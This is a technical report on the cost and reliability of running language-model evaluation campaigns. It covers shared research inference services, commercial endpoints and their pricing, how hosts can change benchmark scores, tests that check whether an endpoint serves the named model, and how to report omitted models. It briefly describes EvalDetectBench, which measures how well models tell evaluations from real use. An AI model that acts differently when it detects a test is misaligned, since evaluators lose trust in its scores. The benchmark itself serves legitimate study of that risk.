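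The status page in ALCF's *User Guide* shows whether a model is live, starting, queued or offline, so the group can tell a slow answer from a model that hasn't loaded. The guide also lists error code 429 for a user who has sent too many requests and 503 for a model server that is offline. The group should repeat any request that returns either code.

FIRST has a batch mode for large workloads. The user submits a file of up to 150,000 requests, and the service starts a separate job that loads the model only for that file. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, batch mode produced 2,117 tokens per second, compared with 1,677 through the gateway at full load. But the batch test's 1,000 requests took only 409 seconds to process, so a 15-minute cold start would have more than tripled the total time. At the same speed, 4,000 answers of 15,000 tokens each would take nearly eight hours, and the cold start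 would add about 3%.

Batch mode suits question-and-answer benchmarks because the group can write every prompt in advance. It doesn't work for agents, whose next prompt depends on the result of their last action, so they have to use the interactive service, where the gateway adds a delay. At one request per second, *FIRST* reports a median response time of 9.2 seconds through the gateway and 3.0 seconds for requests sent directly to the model. For an agent taking 40 steps, that difference adds about four minutes per rollout. The delay would matter most on benchmarks with a time limit.

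Batch users must also have an active allocation at ALCF and put their files in specific folders. The group should count the answers when the job finishes, because some may be missing. In the guide's sample output, a batch of 100,000 requests took 7.7 hours and returned 99,985 responses. Fifteen missing answers would hardly change a score on 100,000 questions, but on a benchmark of 1,000 they would lower the score by up to 1.5 points if the grading software marked them wrong.

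The service generated roughly 10 billion tokens in its first ten months, about 62% of them in 49 batches. That averages roughly 380 tokens per second, less than a fifth of what a single node produced in the batch test. This suggests that the hot models spent much of their time idle, although demand comes in bursts, so users may still have had to wait at times. Argonne accepts the idle time so that researchers can get an answer without waiting for a cold start.

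In one of the service's early uses, researchers ran an evaluation comparing fifteen models with over 50,000 requests. *FIRST* reports that the service cut the total time by 40% because they did not have to set up each model by hand. The answers averaged only about 20 tokens, a little over a million in total, so setup must have been a large part of the work. An evaluation with 15,000-token answers would save the same effort, but as a much smaller share of its total time.

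ALCF's inference service began as a proof of concept. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) announced it in May 2026 as a service for researchers across the country. At the time, it had about 35 models, with around ten loaded at any time, according to *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026). But only people with Argonne or ALCF accounts and, on request, researchers at other Department of Energy laboratories can use it, according to ALCF's *AI Inference*. A university group would presumably need a project at ALCF first.

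### Services for universities

The National Research Platform is easier for a university group to join. The National Science Foundation supports it, and it is free to researchers and educators at institutions in InCommon, a US network for shared logins, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*. Users need an account, a project space on the cluster and a personal access key, which the platform calls a "token". Tokens of text, which are unrelated to this key, are free to users.

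The National Research Platform's *Fair Use Policy* allows each person two requests in progress at a time for Kimi K2.6, four for GLM-4.7 and sixteen for gpt-oss-120b. If each answer has 15,000 tokens and arrives at 50 tokens per second, a run of 1,000 questions would take about 42 hours on Kimi and just over five on gpt-oss. Running four benchmarks of that size four times each would take about four weeks on Kimi.

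Groups that need more than the normal limits can arrange this with the administrators in advance or run their own copy of the model on the platform. The San Diego Supercomputer Center and the university network organisation Internet2 contributed GPU nodes, so their users get twice the normal limits. Internet2 (2026) announced in September that it was providing more capacity for the platform together with the equipment maker Cisco.

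Demand can quickly outgrow donated hardware, as NHR@FAU's service in Germany shows. The centre launched the service in October 2025 as an experiment without dedicated funding. By June 2026 it had issued more than 200 access keys and was handling up to a million requests and over 2 billion tokens on a busy day. Twelve open-weight models writing 1,000 long answers each would produce about 180 million tokens, or 9% of that daily volume. One of the heaviest users processed almost 5 billion tokens in four weeks, more than 15% of the total.

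Some requests took up to 45 minutes, and on 22 June the centre began to limit use. It also removed several of its largest models, including Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3. NHR@FAU has many more GPUs, but most of its grants do not allow it to set nodes aside permanently for a service like this. The service relied on six GPUs from research groups in Hof and Würzburg, one small GPU from the university, and temporary additions that the centre's director paid for.

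The centre's users praised the service for evaluation, among other uses. One used it to benchmark web agents. Another said it made possible a study comparing the centre's models with commercial ones, but found that sessions with Kimi K2.6 stalled in a queue. The centre attributes at least part of the poor performance to the cards, which had little room for the cache and slower memory than the best data-centre GPUs. Such slowness could lower a model's score on a benchmark that stops each attempt after a fixed time.

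### What pooling saves and what it costs

Pooling saves the most when many people each send a few requests. Fifty users running separate copies of a model might each leave a node almost idle, while one shared copy can serve them all and keep its GPUs busy. An evaluation campaign has thousands of questions to send at once, so it can fill a node on its own. Pooling mainly saves such a campaign the staff time needed to get each model working.

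In return, the group gives up control over which models it can test. In mid-2026, ALCF's guide listed models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia, among others, but none of the Chinese Kimi, GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek models. A leaderboard that relied on the service would have left out many of the strongest open-weight models. However, Salim (2026) said in a talk for Argonne's training programme that ALCF was continually adding newly released models, and users can also request one.

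Other operators have deployed new models faster. The Czech national service had Kimi K2.6 running on the day of its release, according to e-INFRA CZ's *National LLM Service Hosted at CERIT-SC Crosses 100 Billion Processed Tokens Milestone*.

Shared services also remove models. The National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* describes a rotating catalogue and recommends gpt-oss-120b for work that others need to reproduce. Groups can ask the platform to mark a model as in use for research, so that administrators warn them before removing it. NHR@FAU gave its users about five weeks' notice. A group halfway through testing Kimi K2.6 would have had to finish in that time or move to different hardware, perhaps with different precision.

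In its annual report, ALCF describes its service as more stable than commercial models that can change without notice. This is a fair advantage because ALCF has no commercial reason to alter a model, but it still decides when to update the software and which precision to use. Argonne lets users look up how it has configured each model on Sophia. A group should save that record with its results, along with the date and the exact name of the model's files, so that it can run the same version itself if the service drops the model.

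Researchers usually pay nothing for the tokens they use on these services, so the centre bears the cost. e-INFRA CZ spent about $1 million on two Nvidia systems with eight GPUs each. Adding 20% for power, cooling and staff and spreading the total over three years gives roughly $33,300 a month. The same month's tokens would have cost about $25,800 at Chinese providers' prices or $137,900 at rates similar to those for Anthropic's Sonnet models, so the case for the service depends heavily on which alternative its users could buy.

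NHR@FAU decided against charging users, although this would protect its budget. Every new user would need approval from someone with a budget, students would lose access, and the centre would have to hire people to run the billing. It therefore has to ration the service. Clemson Research Computing and Data's *Introducing the RCD LLM Service* (2026) describes a gentler method, with no fixed quota and a scheduler that shares capacity between users. This would suit a campaign that can run overnight, though its finishing time would depend on how much other people were using the service.

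Virginia Tech ARC's *LLMs via Open OnDemand* may suit large runs better. It offers a private copy of a model with no limit on requests, and users can choose from models publicly available on Hugging Face. This keeps most of the convenience of a shared service, but the GPU time comes out of the group's own allocation, even when the GPUs are idle. Preparing all the questions before starting the model reduces that idle time.

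## Using commercial endpoints

A group that wants to test closed models, or has no GPU time for open-weight ones, has to buy tokens. It usually buys access to a closed model from the developer, but can usually choose between hosts for an open-weight one. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, sells access to its open-weight GLM-5.2 model, and so do 17 other companies that Artificial Analysis tracks. Each third-party host sets its own price and configures its own software, so the choice of host can affect both the bill and the model's score.

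### Renting GPUs or buying tokens

For an open-weight model, the alternative to an endpoint is to rent GPUs. The cost per token then depends on how fast the GPUs write and how much of the rented time the group actually uses:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU price × number of GPUs × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × share of time in use)

Eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each cost $20 an hour. If together they generate 5,000 tokens per second, which is an assumed speed, they produce 18 million tokens an hour at $1.11 per million. If they generate tokens for only a quarter of the hour, because they are loading a model or waiting for the last few answers to finish, the same $20 buys 4.5 million tokens at $4.44 per million.

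| Speed of the eight GPUs | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,117 tokens per second (measured at Argonne) | $2.62 | $5.25 | $10.50 |
| 5,000 tokens per second (assumed) | $1.11 | $2.22 | $4.44 |
| 20,000 tokens per second (assumed) | $0.28 | $0.56 | $1.11 |

The measured speed is for Llama 3.3 70B on A100s, which should rent for less than $2.50 per GPU-hour, so the cost in the first row is somewhat too high. Even so, the endpoints are much cheaper. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of $0.21 per million tokens for the same model. To match that price, the eight GPUs would have to generate about 26,000 tokens per second continuously, more than twelve times the speed Argonne measured. A host can probably charge so little because requests from many customers keep its GPUs fully loaded.

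Renting GPUs competes better with commercial endpoints on price when the model is larger. When GLM-5.2 was released in June, its developer charged $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.26 if the endpoint had recently processed them, and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The three cheapest third-party hosts charged $0.54, $1.00 and $1.80 per million output tokens. Generating 1,000 answers of 15,000 tokens each would cost $66 from the developer and between $8 and $27 from those hosts. On rented GPUs, at the assumed 5,000 tokens per second, it would cost $17 if the GPUs were always busy and $67 if they were busy a quarter of the time. Eight 80 GB GPUs may not be enough, however, since the previous version, GLM-5.1, fits on them only at 4-bit precision.

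Price comparison sites can mislead an evaluation group. Artificial Analysis ranks GLM-5.2's hosts by a blended price that assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. The developer's blended price is about $0.90, a fifth of what it charges for output. Almost all the tokens in a benchmark with short questions and long reasoning are output, so output prices are a better basis for comparison.

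The savings from shopping around also vary by model. Blended prices for GLM-5.2 differ 25.5-fold between hosts, and those for gpt-oss-120b differ 8.9-fold, starting at $0.04 (Artificial Analysis). But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts' list prices for many models stayed close to the developer's in late 2025, while speed, context limits and error handling varied much more. Its data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts and employs the paper's authors.

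### When GPU time is free and cash is scarce

The break-even price matters less to a group with an allocation of GPU-hours. The group cannot convert those hours into dollars, and unused hours expire, so using them to run another open-weight model costs almost no cash. Even an endpoint at $0.21 per million tokens uses money that the group needs for closed models.

Testing twelve open-weight models on 42 benchmarks takes 504 runs. If every model were priced at what GLM-5.2's developer charges for it, the tokens would cost about $33,000, and the allocation would clearly be the better choice. If every model were priced at $0.21 per million tokens, the total would be about $1,600, which could easily be less than the cost of the staff time needed to get twelve models working on a cluster. It makes sense to use the allocation for models that fit on it, as long as the hours last, and to buy tokens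 for models that are too large, too hard to install or needed too urgently.

### Batch discounts, caching and rate limits

Many companies charge half price for batch requests. The group uploads all its prompts together, and the company returns the answers when it has spare capacity, usually within a day. Like Argonne's batch mode, this suits question-and-answer benchmarks but not agents.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear account of the saving in *EvalDetectBench*. Their benchmark measures how well models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A judge model reads a transcript, then a question about its origin. They used token counts and January 2026 list prices to estimate the cost of repeating their experiments.

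| How the group sends the requests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| All at full price | $4,369 |
| Only the Anthropic judge models in batches | $2,627 |
| All in batches | $2,184 |

The middle row shows what the group actually did. Batching saved $1,742, so the batched calls would have cost $3,484 at full price, about 80% of the total. Batching everything else would have saved only another $443. A group with limited time should therefore set up batching first for the company where it spends most of its money. The table leaves out the experiment used to choose the questions, which would have cost $4,642, more than everything else combined.

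Caching matters more for agents, because many endpoints charge less for the history that a scaffold resends at every step. In the earlier 40-step rollout, the agent sends 1.29 million input tokens, but only 61,500 of them are new. At the GLM-5.2 developer's prices, the rollout costs $1.89 without caching and $0.49 if every repeated token gets the discount. 400 such rollouts cost $758 without caching and $197 with the full discount.

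The discount normally applies only to text at the start of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier one, so a scaffold that puts the current time at the top of each prompt will lose it. *EvalDetectBench* puts the long transcript first and the question last, so several questions about one transcript can share the cached text. Its cost estimates don't account for caching, which would reduce the input cost for Anthropic's models by 30–40% in experiments with several questions per transcript.

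Input charges also change the comparison with rented GPUs. The cached rollout costs $0.49 and produces only 20,000 output tokens, or about $25 per million output tokens. GPUs that look expensive for question answering may be competitive for agents, provided the group runs enough rollouts at once to keep them busy.

Rate limits determine how long these runs take. With a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, a run of 1,000 long answers (about 15 million tokens) would take at least 75 minutes. The 400 agent rollouts would take about 44 hours if the limit counts cached text. A group should ask for a higher limit before the campaign starts. He et al. found that rapid requests to a single host could trigger limits that made the host look unavailable.

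They also found that one developer had published separate peak and off-peak prices, while the aggregator they used charged a flat rate. An aggregator resells access to many hosts through one account. A group that can run evaluations overnight may save money by buying directly from the developer.

### How a host can change a score

Evaluation campaigns often combine several ways of running models. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages. It ran two closed models through their developers' endpoints, four large open-weight models through the aggregator OpenRouter, and three smaller ones on the team's own A100s. Both closed models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model tested, averaged 62.6 points, compared with 78.9 for Claude Opus 4.8.

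That gap is probably mostly real, but the host could account for some of it. Artificial Analysis has accuracy results for eleven of GLM-5.2's hosts. Nine reached at least 93% of the score of a carefully configured copy, while the other two reached 75% and 73%. If the host at 73% lowered dialogue-game scores by the same proportion, a model that should score 86 would score about 63. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader who doesn't know which host ran the model cannot rule it out.

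Precision is the best-known cause of such differences, and hosts do not always disclose it. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosts for GLM-5.2, and only six of the names include a precision, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits. He and colleagues found large differences in accuracy even between endpoints with the same precision label.

A second cause is the software that formats the conversation. Before passing a prompt to the model, the host inserts markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and earlier answers. Their arrangement is called a chat template, and a model can do worse if the template differs from the one its developer used in training. The host's software also has to recognise tool calls in the model's output. On a tool-calling test, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% through some hosts, compared with 37% for the reference copy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

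Limits on answer length can distort results even more. If a model needs 40,000 tokens to solve a problem and the host stops it at 16,000, the grading software marks the unfinished answer wrong. For this reason, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on a set of hard questions. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference, so an unexpectedly small bill is a warning sign.

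The group can also cause the fault itself. In an early run, He and colleagues set their token limit too low, which made a strong model appear severely degraded until they corrected the limit.

### Comparisons of hosts serving the same model

He and colleagues tested six open-weight models through an aggregator. They restricted each request to one host and turned off the aggregator's option to switch to another. Their larger tests used 150 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU, and 100 programming problems from HumanEval.

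Most hosts of the same model scored within a few points of each other. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored between 56% and 96% on GSM8K across eleven hosts. Cloudflare had the lowest score and charged $1.27 per million tokens, while DeepInfra, the cheapest host at $0.21, scored 96%. With 150 questions, the standard error is about 4 points for the lowest score and 1.6 points for the highest, so chance cannot explain the 40-point gap. The cause is unknown, and He and colleagues note that the aggregator might have contributed.

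The same Cloudflare endpoint looked almost normal on MMLU, where it scored 78% in a range of 78% to 84%. On HumanEval it scored 63%, while DeepInfra scored 84%. A quick check with multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the problem.

Higher-priced hosts tended to be faster in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but price had no consistent relationship with accuracy. In a set of smaller tests, always choosing the cheapest host led to a score more than 5 points below the best host's in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for always choosing the most expensive.

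Artificial Analysis now measures this regularly. As Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains, each host's copy of a model attempts 500 tool-calling tasks three times, 250 hard questions ten times, and 25 questions about long documents 25 times. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on its own copy, divides the host's score by that result, and averages the three percentages. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers fifteen hosts, including these seven:

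| Host | Accuracy compared with the reference | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 | 11.2 | 3.4% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | $0.09 | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Cerebras | 92% | $0.76 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 | 3.7 | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 | 16.6 | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 | 6.3 | 0.0% |

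CoreWeave looks like the best choice for a group that can wait and whose software retries failed requests. But the average can hide a serious weakness. A host that scored 22% instead of 37% on tool calls and matched the reference on everything else would still get 86% overall, so a group testing agents should check the tool-calling result separately.

The problem affects some models more than others. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above the reference.

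### Tests of whether an endpoint serves the named model

Comparing benchmark scores can reveal a weak host, but it says little about whether the host is running the right model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. The group collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy, then measures how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two:

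difference = similarity within the endpoint's answers + similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the difference is 0.12. To see whether chance could produce that, the group repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 0.12 or more, the endpoint is probably serving something else.

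With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change, such as lower precision or added training, 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of Meta's original parameters, but it was not necessarily worse, so those endpoints might not have scored lower on a benchmark.

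*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found serious weaknesses in this kind of test. The test rarely detected reduced precision in smaller models. With larger models, a host could escape detection by sending only some requests to a substitute. The test can also raise false alarms, because two unaltered copies of a model can produce noticeably different text when they run on different software.

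Later methods try to fix these problems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that ranks each answer from the endpoint among several answers from a trusted copy. If both are the same model, the endpoint's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares outputs token by token. Its trial used 2,000 prompts on five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, always asking for the most likely next token, and the results varied substantially between hosts. But a harmless difference in the chat template can also produce a bad result.

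These tests are most useful as a cheap way to detect differences between an endpoint's model and a trusted copy. A university group cannot use them on a closed model because it has no trusted copy to compare against. For an open-weight model, the group still has to run part of the benchmark on both copies to find out whether a difference affects the score.

### Endpoints that change or disappear

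A good result for a host may not last. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest host with acceptable accuracy and availability changed in four of 17 cases over the first interval and two of 18 over the second. The causes included rate limits, a host that stopped offering the model, and one apparent drop in quality. Prices hardly moved, so checking the price list would not have revealed these changes.

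The accuracy ranking of hosts can reverse over a year. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an August 2025 comparison by Artificial Analysis, which tested hosts of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition and averaged 32 runs for each. The technology blogger Nils Durner reports that Amazon Bedrock was about 10% behind the leading host on that test and 6.3 points behind on a science test. Bedrock later scored higher and now has the highest accuracy in the table above, although the newer index uses different tests. A group relying on the 2025 results would have avoided what is now one of the most accurate hosts.

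Closed models carry an additional risk because nobody else can host them after the developer withdraws them. OpenAI shut down text-ada-001, the cheapest text model in HELM's accounts, in January 2024. The model's answers stored by HELM are still available, but no one can test it on new questions. A group that has saved an open-weight model's files can move it to another host or its own GPUs.

Developers can also update a model without changing the name customers use to request it. If a company offers a dated version as well as a general name, the group should request the dated version. This removes the most obvious source of change, although the surrounding software may still change.

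### Sending private questions to a company

Some groups keep their test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. But to test a closed model, a group has to send those questions to the company that made it. Testing eight closed models from four companies sends every question to all four. If the group uses an aggregator, another company may also see the text.

A company may promise not to train on customers' requests or to delete them quickly, but the group has no way to check. Removing the group's name from the requests might not prevent the company from recognizing them as tests. Given one test transcript and one ordinary transcript, the twelve models in *EvalDetectBench* would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. A company could therefore use a model to search its logs for likely benchmark questions. *EvalDetectBench* provides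 no evidence that any company does this.

Using a commercial judge model can expose even more of the test, because the judge usually receives the correct answer as well as the question. Running an open-weight judge on the group's own GPUs keeps the answer key private and costs little or no cash.

The group can also limit how many questions it exposes. It might split 1,000 private questions into four sets of 250 and test closed models on one set each year. The standard error of a 50% score would rise from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but three-quarters of the questions would remain unseen after the first year.

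Keeping some questions unused also lets the group check for leaks. Suppose a company's new model scores 80% on 200 questions it has received before and 70% on 200 new ones of similar difficulty. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The group can check whether the old questions are simply easier by looking for the same gap in other companies' models.

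### Checking an endpoint

For an open-weight model, the check starts with a reference run on the group's own GPUs, using the developer's original parameters and recommended settings. About 250 questions may be enough if they resemble the real benchmark. At 15,000 tokens per answer, eight GPUs generating an assumed 5,000 tokens per second in total would finish in 12.5 minutes. Including 15 minutes to load the model, the run uses under 4 GPU-hours and costs about $9 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The largest models need more hardware. Artificial Analysis used eight Nvidia B300s, a recent and expensive GPU, for its reference copy of Kimi K3.

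The questions should include some with long answers. Moonshot's test suite for companies that host its models uses a mathematics competition because long answers reveal cache faults and accuracy losses from rounding that short benchmarks miss, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. If the campaign includes agents, the check should also include tool calls.

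The reference run can itself be wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 with vLLM, the program behind Argonne's service. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls, all correctly formatted, but the first attempt on vLLM was badly broken. Durner found differences of 10 points or more between two self-hosted copies of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on different GPUs and software. If the developer runs an endpoint, the group should send it the same questions. Developers may also publish the settings to use, as Moonshot AI does in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

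The group then sends the same questions to the host it plans to use. If it goes through an aggregator, it should name that host in every request and turn off automatic switching. Suppose only the reference is right on 6% of the 250 questions and only the host is right on 3%. That 3-point gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it could be chance. A gap of 8 points would be a good reason to choose another host.

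During the campaign, the group should save enough information to explain a strange score later:

| What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Host, exact model name and date of each request | A switch to another host or version |
| Stated precision and context limit | Rounding, or missing parts of long documents |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and token limit | Different defaults on different hosts |
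| Tokens used and the reason each answer ended | Answers cut off before they were finished |
| Errors and retries | Failed requests marked as wrong answers |

Saving errors is more useful if the software also checks that each answer contains text. Li, He and colleagues found that some hosts return the wrong error code or an empty error message, which a scaffold could treat as a real answer.

Finally, the group repeats part of the test when the campaign ends, which is the only step that also works for closed models. It can run the same 100 questions twice on the first day to measure how often the endpoint's answers differ between runs, then once more on the last day. If the two early runs differ on 8 questions, and the first and last runs differ on 20, the endpoint has probably changed. The dates in the saved records may show when it changed, and the group can rerun the affected models or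 publish the two sets of results separately.

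## Choosing which models to run and reporting what was left out

Few groups can afford to run every model they want to test. Readers of the published table may assume that a missing model was weak or unimportant when it was too expensive to run.

### Fewer tests for expensive models

In *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on mathematics problems in 22 languages, including 18 that earlier benchmarks had mostly neglected. They wanted to compare three prompt designs: the problem in the target language, the same problem with an instruction to reason in English, and a machine translation of the problem into a widely used language.

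Running all three designs on every model would have cost too much, so the group estimated the cost first. Each language has 500 problems, and the group allowed 2,000 output tokens per answer, or a million per language. With 22 languages, one design costs 22 times a model's price per million output tokens, and all three cost 66 times that price.

| Models | Price per million output tokens | Prompt designs | Estimated cost |
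|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-4-31B | $0.14 to $0.38 | 3 | $65.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, Qwen3.5-35B | $0.80 to $1.00 | 3 | $171.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.5-122B | $2.25 to $2.40 | 1 | $152.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.50 | 1 | $55.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | $15.00, halved by batching | 1 | $165.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $16.00 | 1 | $352.00 |
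| **Total** | | | **$961.84** |

The other fourteen models are open-weight and have at most 14 billion parameters. The estimate excludes them, presumably because the group ran them on its own hardware.

Running all thirteen models in the table with three prompt designs would have cost about $2,412. Under the cheaper plan, Hämmerl and colleagues did not try the alternative prompts on any closed model, so their finding that these prompts brought little improvement for most models does not cover closed models. They avoided a worse problem by using the same basic prompt for every model in their main results table. If they had reported each model's best result, the cheap models would have had three chances at a high score and the expensive ones only one.

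The price for Claude Haiku 4.5 also looks high. Hakimov and colleagues, who tested models on dialogue games in 30 languages, list $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's most expensive line. Haiku makes up 37% of the estimate, so a mistake in its price could have kept other models out of the full comparison.

The dialogue-game study cost $2,949 at list prices, and the two closed models accounted for $2,227 of that. The total includes $162 for the three models that the team ran on its own GPUs, although no company charged for their tokens. One of the three, the Swiss model Apertus, had no list price, so the team used the price of another model of similar size.

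The study left out three EU-funded models, EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, because of the budget and because each model took two to four days to run. Hakimov and colleagues consider them the most useful models to add, since the study is largely about how well AI serves the EU's official languages. If each cost as much as Apertus, all three would have added less than $200, so the six to twelve days of running time were probably the bigger obstacle.

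The team also ran each language only once per model. A second run would have cost $722 for all seven open-weight models and three times as much for the two closed models. A group in this position could reasonably repeat only the cheap models if the table shows the number of runs and gives the average. Keeping the better of two runs, however, inflates the score by an average of 0.56 times the standard deviation between runs. That is about 2.5 points for an agent benchmark with 50 tasks and an average variance of 0.10 between attempts at the same task.

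### Averages with missing parts

A missing benchmark can change a comparison even when every model appears in the table. The dialogue-game study uses fourteen games in most languages but only thirteen in Chinese, because Wordle needs five-letter words. Every model does badly at Wordle, so leaving it out raises the Chinese scores by two to six points.

GLM-5.2 scored 71.3 in Chinese and 69.9 in Greek, its next-best language. Hakimov and colleagues present Chinese as the model's strongest language, but the missing game could account for the whole 1.4-point difference. It is less likely to explain all of Qwen3.6's 6.1-point lead in Chinese.

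Skipping a hard benchmark for an expensive model can inflate that model's average. Suppose two models would each score 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, but the group can afford to run the second model only on the easy one. The first model's average is then 60% and the second's is 80%. The group should compare them only on the benchmark that both completed, or leave the second model's average blank.

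### Old entries beside new ones

Princeton University's *HAL* team has paused adding new models to its agent leaderboard, whose costs appear earlier, to work on measuring reliability. The notice announcing the pause was still on the leaderboard's home page in mid-November 2026. The page highlights the top three entries on each of nine benchmarks, and none of the 27 uses a model released in 2026. A reader could easily mistake the best agent the team had tested for the best one available.

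The pause makes sense because money is limited. At average cost, the original $40,000 would have paid for eight runs each of only about ten combinations of model and benchmark, instead of the 81 combinations that Hugging Face counts. The team can either keep the table current or find out how much its scores depend on chance, which would be hard for readers to do themselves.

Old entries can also reflect old software. In late November 2025, the team published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the paper-reproduction benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then told the team about a better scaffold that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and Princeton University announced on 3 December that the benchmark was solved. With the new scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grading, which had wrongly marked eight of the 45 tasks as failed.

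The older Opus 4.1 is still third, with 51.1% in the original scaffold. Its run cost $412, while Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost $87. Some of the gap in score and cost must come from the newer model, but nobody can tell how much without running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code. The page also has no manually corrected score for Opus 4.1, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 77.8% and 51.1%.

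A group can detect this kind of drift by rerunning one cheap, older model whenever it adds new ones. With 1,000 questions and the same variance of 0.10, two runs of an unchanged model should differ by less than about 2.8 points in 95% of cases. A larger shift suggests that the software, endpoint or grading has changed, and that the group needs to rerun the old entries or put them in a separate table.

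### Token limits that change the ranking

In *PLURAMATH*, the 2,000-token output limit probably affected the ranking. Hämmerl and colleagues report that models often failed to finish reasoning within the limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in the required format only about 26% of the time and scored about 6%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always used the right format and scored much higher.

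Their preliminary tests also support this. In English, gpt-oss-120b scored 24.6% at medium reasoning effort and 15.6% at high effort, most likely because longer reasoning left fewer tokens for the answer. The limit may also not have applied equally to every model. Gemini's outputs in the 18 added languages averaged 3,891 tokens, nearly twice the stated maximum, though a difference in how the group counted tokens could explain some of the excess.

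In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested the effect of token limits on four open-weight models. They gave each model 2,017 questions from three benchmarks at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 answers. They counted any answer cut off by the limit as wrong.

| Benchmark | Leader at 256 tokens | Leader at 1,024 tokens | Leader at 4,096 tokens |
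|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, 1,319 questions) | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, 500 questions) | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8%* |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, 198 questions) | Llama 3 8B, 7.1%* | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0%* |

*The lead over the second-placed model could easily be chance.

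The leader changed on every benchmark, but the evidence for a reversal is strongest on GSM8K, where Llama's early lead and gpt-oss-20b's later lead were both statistically significant. On GPQA, the small Llama model had a significant lead at 512 tokens and the large one at 1,024. On MATH-500, only Llama 3.3 70B ever had a significant lead, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

Much of the effect comes from answers that were cut off by the token limit. Qwen-3 32B scored 7.7% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 91.5% with 4,096. Even at the highest limit, it left 59.7% of its GPQA answers unfinished. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished at 4,096 tokens, Qwen came first with 86.7%, although gpt-oss-20b led on the full set. The full results are better for a user who needs short answers, because an unfinished answer is useless to them. Someone interested in mathematical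 ability would want a higher limit.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a correct answer at a lower token limit and a wrong one at a higher limit. They interpret this as overthinking, meaning that extra reasoning led the model to a wrong answer. This is doubtful because their prompts do not mention the limit, which only cuts off the text. With the randomness setting at zero, an answer that finishes within 512 tokens should be the same when the limit is 4,096. Ordinary variation between requests seems more likely. Llama 3 8B accounts for 712 of these cases, and it ran on three different hosts.

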